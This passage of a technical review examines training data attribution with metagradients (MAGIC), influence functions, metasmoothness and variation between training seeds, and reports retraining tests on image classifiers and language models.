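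The backward pass begins with a state gradient of 1, because the query is θ itself. At the last step, the point 6 contributes 1 × 0.1 × (6 − 0.9) = 0.51. The curvature of the loss is 3, so going back one step multiplies the state gradient by 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. At the first step, the point contributes 0.7 × 0.1 × (6 − 0) = 0.42. Its metagradient is the sum, 0.93.

The table compares the predictions with the results of repeating the two steps without each point. The last column applies the influence function at θ = 1.53.

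| Point removed | Metagradient prediction | Actual change in θ | Influence-function prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.18 |
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
| 6 | −0.93 | −0.99 | −1.49 |

The influence function gets the wrong sign for the point 1. At the end of training, θ is above 1, so the formula treats the point as pulling θ down and predicts that removing it will raise θ. But θ was below 1 before both steps, so the point pushed θ up each time. The metagradient is correct because it uses the gradients at the values θ had before each step.

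The two methods come to agree as training continues. From the fourth step on, the metagradient also predicts that removing the 1 will raise θ. After 20 steps it predicts a rise of 0.66, close to the influence function's 0.67. This fits the earlier result that influence functions correspond to unrolling a very long stretch of training around a fixed minimum.

### The cost of each query

The backward pass starts from the gradient of one query, so MAGIC needs a separate pass for each query. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

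For a single query, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC, but they can reuse most of that work for other queries. On these figures, MAGIC is faster until the number of queries reaches somewhere between 20 and 100. Attributing 1,000 test images one by one with MAGIC would take more than ten days on the same processor.

This makes MAGIC better suited to investigating a few outputs in detail than to scoring every example in a test set. A query can also be an average, such as the mean loss over a test set. This still takes only one backward pass, but it does not show which training examples affected each test example.

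### When the exact derivative is useless

In Ilyas and Engstrom's retraining tests, MAGIC predicted the effects of small random deletions almost perfectly, but they had chosen the training procedures to make this possible. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help improve the training set-up.

The example with three data points showed that a correct derivative can mispredict a full removal. The error can be much larger if the slope changes erratically. Suppose the output depends on one data weight as

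f(w) = w + 0.01 · sin(1000w)

The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so removing the example lowers the output by about 1. But the function's slope varies between −9 and 11. At w = 1 it is 6.6, so a linear approximation predicts a fall of 6.6. Computing the derivative more precisely would not help, because 6.6 is the correct slope at w = 1, but the slope changes too quickly to predict the effect of removing the example.

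Maclaurin and colleagues found this behaviour in a network with two hidden layers trained for only 50 steps. The final loss changed smoothly with the learning rate when the rate was low, but at high rates training became chaotic and the gradient no longer indicated the broader trend. They therefore started from small learning rates and stopped tuning when the metagradient began to grow.

Metagradients can also become too large for a computer to represent. With SGD, the factor 1 − ηh from the product formula makes the state gradient grow if the curvature h is negative or if ηh is greater than 2. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The state gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step over 30,518 steps. A number that starts at 1 and grows at that rate exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point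 value, about 3 × 10³⁸, after roughly 20,000 steps. The scores were infinite or undefined for 44.7% of the training text.

Lee and colleagues repeated the calculation with a cap on the size of the state gradient. This made every score finite, but the scores predicted the results of retraining no better than chance, with an LDS of 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, based on 12 retrained models each. The capped result is also no longer the exact derivative. But removing the cap would not have solved the problem, even if the computer could store numbers of any size. The output cannot change by anything close to 10³⁸, so a derivative that large can only be accurate for extremely small changes in the weights.

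### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues use the term "metasmooth" for training procedures whose metagradients change slowly as the metaparameters change. To measure this, they choose a direction v in which to change the metaparameters, such as a list of increases and decreases in the data weights, and a small step size h. The average slope over one step is

Δ(w) = [f(w + hv) − f(w)] / h

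They then compare the slopes over two consecutive steps:

S = |Δ(w + hv) − Δ(w)| / h

S is called metasmoothness, but it is lower for smoother procedures. Calculating it takes three training runs, at w, w + hv and w + 2hv. The calculation does not require a metagradient, so a high value cannot come from numerical errors in REPLAY.

In the three-point example, for the direction that changes only the weight on the point 6, S is 0.12 after two training steps and about 0.67 for a model trained to its minimum. The linear prediction is more accurate after two steps, with an error of 6% compared with 33% at the minimum, because the leading error in the Taylor series is S/2 when a weight falls from 1 to 0. For the two-step run, S/2 is 0.06, which equals the difference between the predicted 0.93 and the actual 0.99.

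S depends on the query and has no natural scale, so Engstrom and colleagues also define an empirical version based on the model's parameters. It uses the same three training runs and gives each parameter +1 if it moves in the same direction from the second model to the third as it did from the first to the second, and −1 if it moves in the opposite direction. The score is the average over all the parameters, each weighted by the distance between its values in the first and third models. It ranges from −1 to 1, and here higher is smoother.

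For example, suppose a model has three parameters:

| Change from first to second model | Change from second to third model | Overall distance | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | 3 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | 2 | yes |
| +4 | −3 | 1 | no |

The score is (3 + 2 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The parameter that fluctuated the most has the least weight because it ended close to where it started, so a procedure can get a fairly high score even if some of its parameters behave erratically.

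Engstrom and colleagues tested this measure on ResNet-9 classifiers by changing the pixels of 1,000 training images in a single random direction. The score still strongly predicted how far they could raise the validation loss by following metagradients. Because the test changed pixels, it is less direct evidence about data weights.

### Making training smoother

To find a smoother procedure, Engstrom and colleagues try a range of small modifications and keep the combination with the highest empirical metasmoothness. For ResNet-9, they found that several changes helped:

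- **Larger batches and wider layers.** Both are ordinary settings that developers already adjust.
- **Earlier batch normalization.** This operation rescales a layer's values using their average and spread within the batch. Training was smoother when it came before the layer's nonlinear function instead of after it.
- **Smaller outputs.** Multiplying the output of the final layer by a small constant was one of the most important changes.

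In a later experiment they also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with average pooling. With max pooling, a tiny change can switch which value is largest, creating a kink in the function. For MAGIC's CIFAR-10 test, Ilyas and Engstrom instead used a smooth approximation of the maximum, multiplied the final output by 0.04 and trained on batches of 1,000 images.

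The most accurate ResNet-9 configurations were not always smooth, but the smoothest configurations were nearly as accurate.

Adam and its variants have a problem of their own. Leaving out some details, Adam's update is

θ_new = θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

where m and v are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite when v is zero. This happens, for example, to a parameter that no training example has affected yet. The constant ε does not help, because it is outside the square root.

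The solution is to add another constant inside the root, so that the denominator becomes √(v + ε_root) + ε. With ε_root = 10⁻⁸, the value Ilyas and Engstrom used for GPT-2, the derivative of the root is at most 5,000. For Gemma-2B they used 10⁻⁶, which lowers the limit to 500.

Engstrom and colleagues found that training became less smooth with a much larger ε_root, or with a maximum learning rate that was much too high or too low, so they chose the two together using the empirical measure. Too much stabilization can also prevent learning. When Lee and colleagues increased the damping in their optimizer, the number of arithmetic problems the model solved fell from 189 out of 200 to zero.

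The Bergson guide recommends some of the same changes, along with clipping large gradients, adjusting the weight decay, and normalizing the vectors that attention layers compare. It summarizes much of this advice as finding and controlling spikes in the training loss.

All these changes alter the model that the metagradient describes. If a developer has already trained a model with a standard procedure, MAGIC may not be able to explain it, even if the developer has kept the data order and random seeds. The developer could train a smoother version and attribute that one, but would need further evidence that the results apply to the original model. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without smoothness, no method that adds up fixed scores can make good predictions. If they are right, the limitation comes from the training procedure and would affect other attribution methods too.

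### Starting from a partly trained model

Ilyas and Engstrom also describe a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. They found that this was enough to make the rest of training smooth. The backward pass then stops there, so the scores leave out everything the model learned earlier.

In the two-step example, this would mean treating θ = 0.9 as the fixed starting value. The score of the point 6 falls from 0.93 to 0.51, and the score of the point 1 falls from 0.08 to 0.01. The lower scores correctly describe the effect of skipping each point in the last step only, but they underestimate the effect of removing it from training altogether. The underestimate is proportionally larger for the point 1, because nearly all of its effect came from the first step.

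For a fine-tuned model, the new starting point is often a natural choice. Ilyas and Engstrom attributed only the fine-tuning of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, and Chen and colleagues did the same for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. This can show which fine-tuning examples affected an answer, but not whether the model would have given the same answer without a particular document in its pretraining data.

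Lee and colleagues also applied MAGIC to short stretches in the middle of training. They took saved checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps on new text, and computed scores for only those steps. Unlike the scores for a full run, these scores predicted the results of retraining well, with a typical LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to about zero when the stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the batches were also smaller, which may have contributed to the drop.

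Researchers who use metagradients to choose training data also shorten the backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues applied the data weights only at step 2,800 of a 3,125-step run, so they only had to differentiate through the last tenth of training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) shortens the pass by dividing training into segments, with the aim of handling larger models and data that arrives after training has begun. A short backward pass can be enough for deciding what to train on next. But if a document's main effect came early in training, a pass that covers only the later steps will miss it.

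## One training run or the average of many

A metagradient describes one training run, with specific starting parameters and a specific data order. Both usually depend on a random seed, so retraining on the same data with a new seed produces a different model. An example's "effect" can therefore mean its effect on one run or its average effect over many possible runs.

The effect of removing an example from one training run can differ a lot from the average effect over many runs. The one-parameter model starts at θ = 0 and moves halfway to each of the points 1, 2 and 6 in turn. The table shows the effect of skipping the 6 for every possible order.

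| Order | θ with all three points | θ without the 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3.625 | 1.25 | −2.375 |
| 2, 1, 6 | 3.5 | 1 | −2.5 |
| 1, 6, 2 | 2.625 | 1.25 | −1.375 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 2.25 | 1 | −1.25 |
| 6, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 1.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Average | 2.625 | 1.125 | −1.5 |

The average change is −1.5, but no single run changes by that amount.

### Reducible and irreducible error

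Ilyas and Engstrom make this distinction precise by splitting the squared error of a prediction into two parts. Let f(w) be the output of training with data weights w, which now varies with the seed, and let f̂(w) be a prediction that does not depend on the seed. If E denotes the average over seeds, then

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term on the right is the reducible error, which is zero if a method predicts the average output exactly. The second term, the irreducible error, is the variance of the output between seeds, and it is the same for every method. There is no cross term because the runs' deviations from their average themselves average to zero.

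The error in predicting the change from a removal splits the same way. If a method predicts −1 in the example above, its reducible error is (−1 + 1.5)² = 0.25 and its irreducible error is 0.49, for a total of 0.74. Even a perfect prediction of the average would typically miss an individual run by about 0.7.

If the starting parameters, the data order and all other randomness are fixed, f(w) has only one possible value for each w, so it equals its average and the irreducible error is zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution. They argue that people often want to know how an example affected a specific model, which they cannot learn from a prediction about the average newly trained model.

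### Is one run the harder task?

Ilyas and Engstrom also argue that single-model attribution is the harder problem. Someone who could perfectly predict every individual run could average those predictions over seeds to perfectly predict the average. But someone who knew only that the average was −1.5 couldn't work out whether a particular order gives −0.75 or −2.5.

This is correct for perfect predictions, but a metagradient gives only a linear prediction, and averaging takes a lot of computation because every seed needs its own training run and backward pass. If the effect's standard deviation between runs is r times its average, estimating the average with a standard error of 10% takes about 100r² seeds. In the example r is 0.47, so the estimate would need 22 randomly chosen orders. At 15 minutes per query, the time MAGIC needed for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 22 seeds would take five and a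 half hours. With r = 3, it would take 900 seeds and more than nine days.

Erratic training functions need even more seeds. Suppose that in the previous section's sine example, the seed also shifts the wave by a random amount ξ:

f(w) = w + 0.01 · sin(1000w + ξ)

Removing the example lowers the output of every run by 1, give or take 0.02. The average output over seeds is w, which has a slope of 1. But the slope of an individual run can be anywhere from −9 to 11, and estimating the average slope to within about 0.1 would take 5,000 seeds. Single-model attribution is harder to do perfectly, but here the average effect predicts how removal changes each run's output far better than that run's exact derivative does.

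Whether to measure an example's effect on one run or its average effect over many depends on what the user plans to do. Explaining an existing model's answer requires the effect on the run that produced that model. A developer who plans to delete data and retrain with a new seed needs the average, because the old run's scores include effects that depend on the old seed. These seed-dependent effects can be large. Lee and colleagues found that MAGIC's rankings of text blocks hardly carried over to other seeds.

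### Single examples and training noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured how much the effect of one training image varies between runs. They treated the effect as a random quantity with a mean and a variance. To sample it, they trained ten models with the image and ten without it, and used the last five checkpoints from each run. They kept the datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One dataset had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10.

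For each pair, they tested whether the average effect of real retraining differed from zero. The table shows the average p-values for a small convolutional network. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an effect.

| Training images | Starting parameters vary | Only data order varies |
|---|---|---|
| 150 digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Most effects of individual training examples were small compared with the noise, and the starting parameters caused more of that noise than the data order did. Larger models were noisier. When only the data order varied, the average p-value on the digits rose to 0.370 with one more layer and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA.

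These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so 0.692 is suspiciously high. The variance calculation also compares models with different seeds, and pairing runs that share a seed could remove some of the noise.

Nguyen and colleagues found a small number of pairs with consistent effects, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. Consistent scores are not enough to identify these pairs. On the digits with varying starting parameters, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, although the real effects were much less consistent. Averaging did not make the estimates accurate either. In the same setting, the average scores of influence functions and the other methods did not correlate with the average effects of retraining.

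### Attribution for a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, include the variation between runs in what attribution should predict. Training on the same dataset with different random seeds produces a distribution of models, and so a distribution of values for the query. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between this distribution and the one produced when the example is removed from the training data. The difference can be measured by the change in the mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

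*f-INE* (2025) proposes a related definition based on a hypothesis test. An example counts as influential if the distributions of gradient dot products with and without it are easy to tell apart.

Averaging over training runs can hide a training example's effect when the model has two minima. Suppose a model's output is θ², and training minimizes ½ Σ w_i (θ² − x_i)² on the points 1, 2 and 6 with equal weights w_i. The minima are at θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73, and the starting value determines which one a run reaches. If half of the runs end at each, the average θ is 0. Removing the 6 moves the minima to 1.22 and −1.22. The average is still 0, although θ is 0.51 closer to 0 in every run and its variance across runs has halved.

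Real networks also have examples that affect the mean and the variance differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues drew 20 random subsets that each left out 10% of the data, and trained 50 models on each. They compared the top 10% of subsets by effect on the mean with the top 10% by effect on the variance. The overlap was 8% for a network that predicts the strength of concrete and 11% for one that classifies digits, close to the 10% expected by chance.

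### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive the influence-function formula without assuming a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, by following SGD for a long time:

1. Lower the weight on example j slightly, and let r_t be the rate at which this changes the parameters at step t. It starts at zero, and each step updates it by

   r_(t+1) = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/B) ∇L(z_j, θ_t)

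The last term appears only when j is in the batch. Unrolling this recurrence gives the product formula, with all of j's appearances included.

2. Average over the random batches. With n training examples, j is in a batch of size B with probability B/n, so the expected change in r_t is

   η_t [(1/n) ∇L(z_j, θ_t) − H r_t]

   where H is the Hessian of the average loss at θ_t.

3. Suppose the run approaches a local minimum θ*. The gradient of example j and the Hessian then approach fixed values.

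4. Let the learning rate shrink slowly, for example as 1/t. The steps add up to an unlimited total distance, so r_t has time to settle, while the noise from the random batches dies out.

5. At that point the expected change is zero, so H r = (1/n) ∇L(z_j, θ*). In every direction where the loss curves upward, the solution is r = (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j, θ*), the influence function for removing j.

The derivation allows each run to reach a different minimum, with its own gradient and Hessian. In the model with two minima, lowering the weight on the 6 from 1 to 0.9 moves the positive minimum by −0.030, and the influence function predicts −0.029. At the negative minimum, both shifts have the opposite sign. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose training several models on all the data and shifting each by its own influence function. The shifted models are approximate samples of the models that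 retraining without the example would produce.

The theorem assumes that the example's gradient has no component in any perfectly flat direction. H r is zero in such a direction, so r would grow without limit if the gradient had a component there. Even under this assumption, r can keep a component along flat directions that depends on the path of training, which the influence function leaves out. The theorem also requires training to converge quickly enough once it is near a minimum. It does not cover runs that end at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions.

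Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give an argument that does not follow the training steps. They assume that the final parameters have a Boltzmann distribution, in which models with a higher loss are exponentially less likely. They prove that influence functions give the best local shift for small changes in an example's weight, in the limit where nearly all the probability is at the lowest loss. The proof also assumes that the example has the same loss at every global minimum.

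Neither proof shows that the shifted models match retrained ones after a full removal. Removing an example can move the minima and also change which one a run reaches. In the model with two minima, if a removal sent 60% of runs to the positive side instead of 50%, the average θ would rise, but the derivatives at the two minima would not predict this. The average prediction is accurate only if such switches are rare or roughly cancel out.

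### Experiments with distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a small network trained on the concrete data. Late in training, the predictions of influence functions and exact unrolling correlated at about 0.9, and they agreed more closely at smaller learning rates. This supports the derivation, but the test compared the two estimates with each other, not with retraining.

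They also tested exact unrolling against leave-one-out retraining on the same data. They trained 500 models on all the data and, for each of four examples, 500 more without that example, using independent seeds. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs, which is what a developer who retrains once with a new seed can expect. When they averaged the runs, the correlation approached 0.9 as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken. But the test used only four examples, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach a correlation of 0.9 by chance about one time in 20.

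In another experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to remove, to improve a vision transformer. They trained ten models with different seeds and compared giving each model its own removal list, based on its own scores, with giving all ten a shared list, based on their average scores. When they retrained the models with the original seeds, both strategies gave better test accuracy than using all the data, and the shared list gave the larger average improvement.

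If the scores had been accurate for individual runs, each model's own list should have worked at least as well. The run-specific part of the scores therefore seems to have been mostly noise. However, reusing a seed does not reproduce the rest of a run exactly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that even a small change in the training set's size can shift the steps at which the other examples appear. MAGIC avoids this by setting examples' weights to 0 instead of deleting them.

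The evidence that influence functions can help predict the average of a distribution of models is stronger than the evidence that they describe the whole distribution. In tests on the concrete and digit data, only exact unrolling captured changes in variance well.

### A wrong answer or a different question

The six orders of 1, 2 and 6 show that a method can be roughly right on average and still fail on individual runs. Averaged over the orders, the influence function predicts that removing the 6 changes θ by −1.125, compared with a true average of −1.5. But the influence function gets the effect of the order backwards, as the earlier comparison of two orders showed.

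Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, distinguish "specification mismatch", where methods estimate different quantities, from "approximation error", where a method estimates its quantity badly. They used a logistic regression on clothing images, a model simple enough that they could calculate several kinds of influence accurately. The effect of taking one extra gradient step on an example was almost uncorrelated with the inverse-Hessian estimate of the effect of training to a new optimum. They recommend testing each method against a reference for the quantity it is meant to estimate.

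Training noise can make this difference look like a large error. Vary and colleagues define λ as the variance of the output across seeds divided by the variance of the average output across training subsets. If a method predicts the averages perfectly, but the test uses only R new runs per subset, the expected correlation is about 1/√(1 + λ/R). The table applies this formula to their median estimates of λ.

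| Model and data | λ | Highest correlation with one run per subset | Runs per subset needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 32 |
| BERT, QNLI (text classification) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 2 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 4 |

Deleting fewer examples generally lowers this limit, because it reduces the differences between subsets without reducing the noise. Using the same seed for every subset could raise the limit, because the ranking doesn't change if the seed adds the same amount to every output.

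Noise does not explain every low score. Wang and colleagues averaged their retraining results over several seeds, and ASTRA with averaging still scored more than twice as high as EK-FAC on ResNet-9. Much of EK-FAC's error there therefore came from mispredicting the average result across training runs.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on every combination of, say, 50 subsets and 32 seeds, for a total of 1,600 runs. They would set the weights of removed examples to 0 so that the rest of each run stayed the same, and calculate each method's scores separately for every seed. The results would distinguish three cases:

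| Type of method | Scores and retraining from the same seed | Scores and retraining both averaged over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for individual runs | agree | agree |
| Accurate only for the average | agree poorly | agree |
| Inaccurate for both | agree poorly | agree poorly |

Another test would be to compare the scores from one seed with the results of retraining with a different seed. If the agreement were as good as with the original seed, the scores would contain no useful information specific to the original run.

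The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* already has much of this structure, because within each of its 50 seeds, the runs with and without an example share their starting parameters and data order. It then averages both the scores and the measured effects over the seeds, so it checks only how well the average scores predict the average effects. Reporting the agreement between scores and effects within each seed would also test the predictions for individual runs.

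## Tests of metagradient scores against retraining

A metagradient is the exact slope of the training function at full data weights, but people usually want to know what happens when some of those weights are set to 0. Only retraining can test how well the slope predicts the result. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC this way on three models in 2025. Other groups have since repeated one of the experiments and applied the method to much longer training runs.

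### MAGIC on three models

| Model | Training data | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 test images |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 passages from Wikipedia (Wikitext), 4 epochs | Loss on 50 test passages |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | About 270,000 instructions with answers | Loss on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |

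For each model, Ilyas and Engstrom set the weights of random subsets of training examples to 0, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC.

With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC achieved a correlation of 0.96 on ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The better of the two earlier methods scored 0.25 on ResNet-9, and neither did better than chance on Gemma-2B. On GPT-2, MAGIC scored close to 1 for small deletions, while the earlier methods stayed below 0.4. A correlation of 0.96 means that the predictions account for roughly 92% of the variation between subsets, compared with about 6% for a correlation of 0.25.

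The LDS only measures how well a method ranks outcomes. In plots for individual test examples, MAGIC's predicted losses also nearly matched the actual values without any adjustment. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to fit on the same plots.

MAGIC became less accurate as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data, because the slopes change as data is removed. Removing a random 20% lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.8, so the slopes that matter are closer to those of a model trained with every weight at 0.8. If all the slopes grew by the same factor, the ranking of the subsets would stay the same. But suppose example A always has a slope of 1, while B's slope starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.02 for each percent of the data that is missing. MAGIC uses the starting slopes, so it ranks A above B, which is right when 1% is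 missing and B's slope is 0.92, but wrong when 20% is missing and B's slope is 1.3.

Ilyas and Engstrom argue that MAGIC is in some sense optimal among linear predictors, since it is almost perfect when the training examples are near their full weights, and only curvature makes it less accurate further away. Their argument is convincing for small deletions. For larger ones, a linear model fitted to retraining results, such as a datamodel, can have slopes that suit the size of the deletion, though fitting it takes far more training runs.

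### Limits of the comparison

All the retraining reused the original seed, so the experiments tested single-model attribution. TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the data order, and TRAK averages over models by design, so some of their error comes from the difference between one run and the average of many. Vary and colleagues estimate that even a perfect prediction of the average would score at most 0.48 on ResNet-9 with one newly seeded run per subset, though reusing one seed could raise that limit. The experiments don't show how much of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 comes from poor approximations and how much from predicting a different quantity.

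Wang and colleagues' tests of ASTRA showed that EK-FAC is also a weak baseline on convolutional networks such as ResNet-9. It would have been harder for MAGIC to beat ASTRA or SOURCE by such a margin.

The deletions were random, which is the easiest case for a method that adds up scores. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) points out that random changes may not represent many of the most important uses, such as removing many closely related examples. Gunn also notes that developers usually have to alter the training procedure significantly to keep the error small when scores are added up, as Ilyas and Engstrom did for ResNet-9.

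Only the ResNet-9 experiment covered a whole training run, which had just 600 steps. The language-model results concern fine-tuning data, so they provide no evidence about pretraining.

### Tests by other groups

The developers of Bergson, several of whom work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote their own implementation of MAGIC and repeated the GPT-2 experiment. They copied the published settings apart from the batch size, which Ilyas and Engstrom had not specified, and ε_root, which they raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models, and *Bergson* reports these results:

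| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

This is good evidence that the original result did not depend on one team's code. It also adds SOURCE, which follows the training path approximately and scored less than half as high as MAGIC. But SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it has the same disadvantage as EK-FAC when the test concerns one run. TrackStar discards the size of each gradient, so its scores are not meant to be added up. The paper does not state what share of the data the developers removed, so its figures cannot be compared exactly with the original ones.

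Chen, Ilyas and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for a language model fine-tuned on simple stories, both with 1% of the training examples removed.

Bergson's developers also tried MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter language model whose creators had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 130 million tokens, most of them from a biosecurity dataset, and scored every token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Then they retrained without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. The test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

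This run took about 1,000 steps at the batch size used, so MAGIC can find influential data in a run somewhat longer than the ResNet-9 run. However, the experiment compared only two retrained models. It does not show whether the scores predicted the size of the effect, or whether a method that uses less compute would have found equally influential tokens.

### Models that learn arithmetic from scratch

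Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on a harder case, in which small language models learn a new skill during pretraining. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture that was half web text and half computer-generated arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four types, in equal amounts. For a problem that starts with 17, multiplies by 2 and adds 6, they look like this:

| Type | Content |
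|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem in a fixed layout, followed by the results of each step, 34 and 40 |
| Primitive facts | Separate calculations with unrelated numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |
| Verbal procedures | The steps in English sentences |
| Code traces | The steps as lines of a program |

The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never addition followed by multiplication. Lee and colleagues tested the models on 200 problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3 to get 156. By the end of training, the smaller model solved 189 of them and the larger one solved all 200. Models trained without arithmetic solved none. A check of the 103,966 web documents in the smaller model's data found no copies of the test problems or their answers, so the skill almost certainly came from the generated data.

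The query was the loss on the answers to held-out problems. Lee and colleagues used Bergson to compute one MAGIC score for each block of 512 tokens.

### Overflow in a full training run

As the section on exact metagradients described, the state gradient overflowed in the 30,518-step run of the 86-million-parameter model, growing by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, a number that starts at 1 reaches 1.0045^t after t steps. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the state gradient passes it when

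t = ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.0045) = 88.7 / 0.00449 ≈ 19,800

At 0.5% this takes 17,800 steps, and at 0.4% it takes 22,200.

The backward pass starts at the end of training, so the overflow destroys the scores of the earliest data. By this estimate, the first 10,700 steps, or 35% of the run, would have no usable scores. The true share was 44.7%, perhaps because some intermediate results were larger than the state gradient. The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, well below the limit, which also suggests that something other than the scores overflowed first.

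Using 64-bit numbers would delay overflow until about 158,000 steps at the same rate of growth. Another option is to divide the state gradient by a known factor whenever it gets too large and record the factors. Neither change would make the slope better at predicting the effect of removing a block.

Lee and colleagues instead capped the size of the state gradient. A cap that shrinks the whole vector preserves the ranking of blocks within a batch but reduces the scores of earlier batches relative to later ones. The capped scores had an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another.

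Each of these figures comes from only 12 retrained models. With so few models, predictions unrelated to the retraining results would typically have a correlation about 0.3 above or below zero, and a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The test therefore rules out the possibility that the capped scores are nearly perfect, as the scores in the earlier experiments were, but they could still be moderately useful.

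### Short windows of training

The method worked much better on short windows of training. Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained for another 100 steps on 25,600 new blocks, and computed attributions for only those steps. For each window they retrained 48 times, removing a random 1% of the blocks each time, and measured the effect on eight queries.

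| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range over the eight queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The scores were accurate even before the model could solve any problems, because the loss on the correct answers was already changing. They were least accurate when the skill was just appearing.

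All of these effects were tiny. In the earliest window, the effect of removing 1% of the blocks typically varied by 0.08% of the loss, and in the last two windows by about 1.1%. Lee and colleagues also found that training on a window changed the number of solved problems by only a few. The high LDS therefore shows that MAGIC can rank small changes in the loss over 100 steps, but not that it can identify the data that gave the model its skill.

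Metagradient scores were less accurate for longer windows. The table shows the results for the 86-million-parameter model, ordered by window length. The length of the 64-block window is derived from the amount of data in it.

| Steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 64 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

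The LDS falls steadily in this order, and windows of equal length have fairly similar scores despite their different batch sizes, which suggests that length matters more than batch size. Lee and colleagues do not name either as the main cause, since they never ran a 100-step window with 512 blocks per step on this model.

Overflow cannot explain the failure at 400 steps, because at the full run's growth rate the state gradient would grow only sixfold over that many steps. The derivative was probably correct but no longer predicted the effect of setting weights to 0. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in their method, AdamW-influence, whose error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

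For comparison, Lee and colleagues also scored the blocks with a plain dot product of gradients at the window's first checkpoint. These scores had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on six windows where MAGIC's was 0.57 to 0.99. The dot product's ranking looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. It still predicted retraining results poorly, so a plausible list of influential examples is weak evidence that a method works.

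The dot product is also a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues planned to include SOURCE and TrackStar, but SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit, and they set up TrackStar incorrectly and did not rerun it. Their results show that following the path of training helps a lot, but they don't show that it has to be followed exactly.

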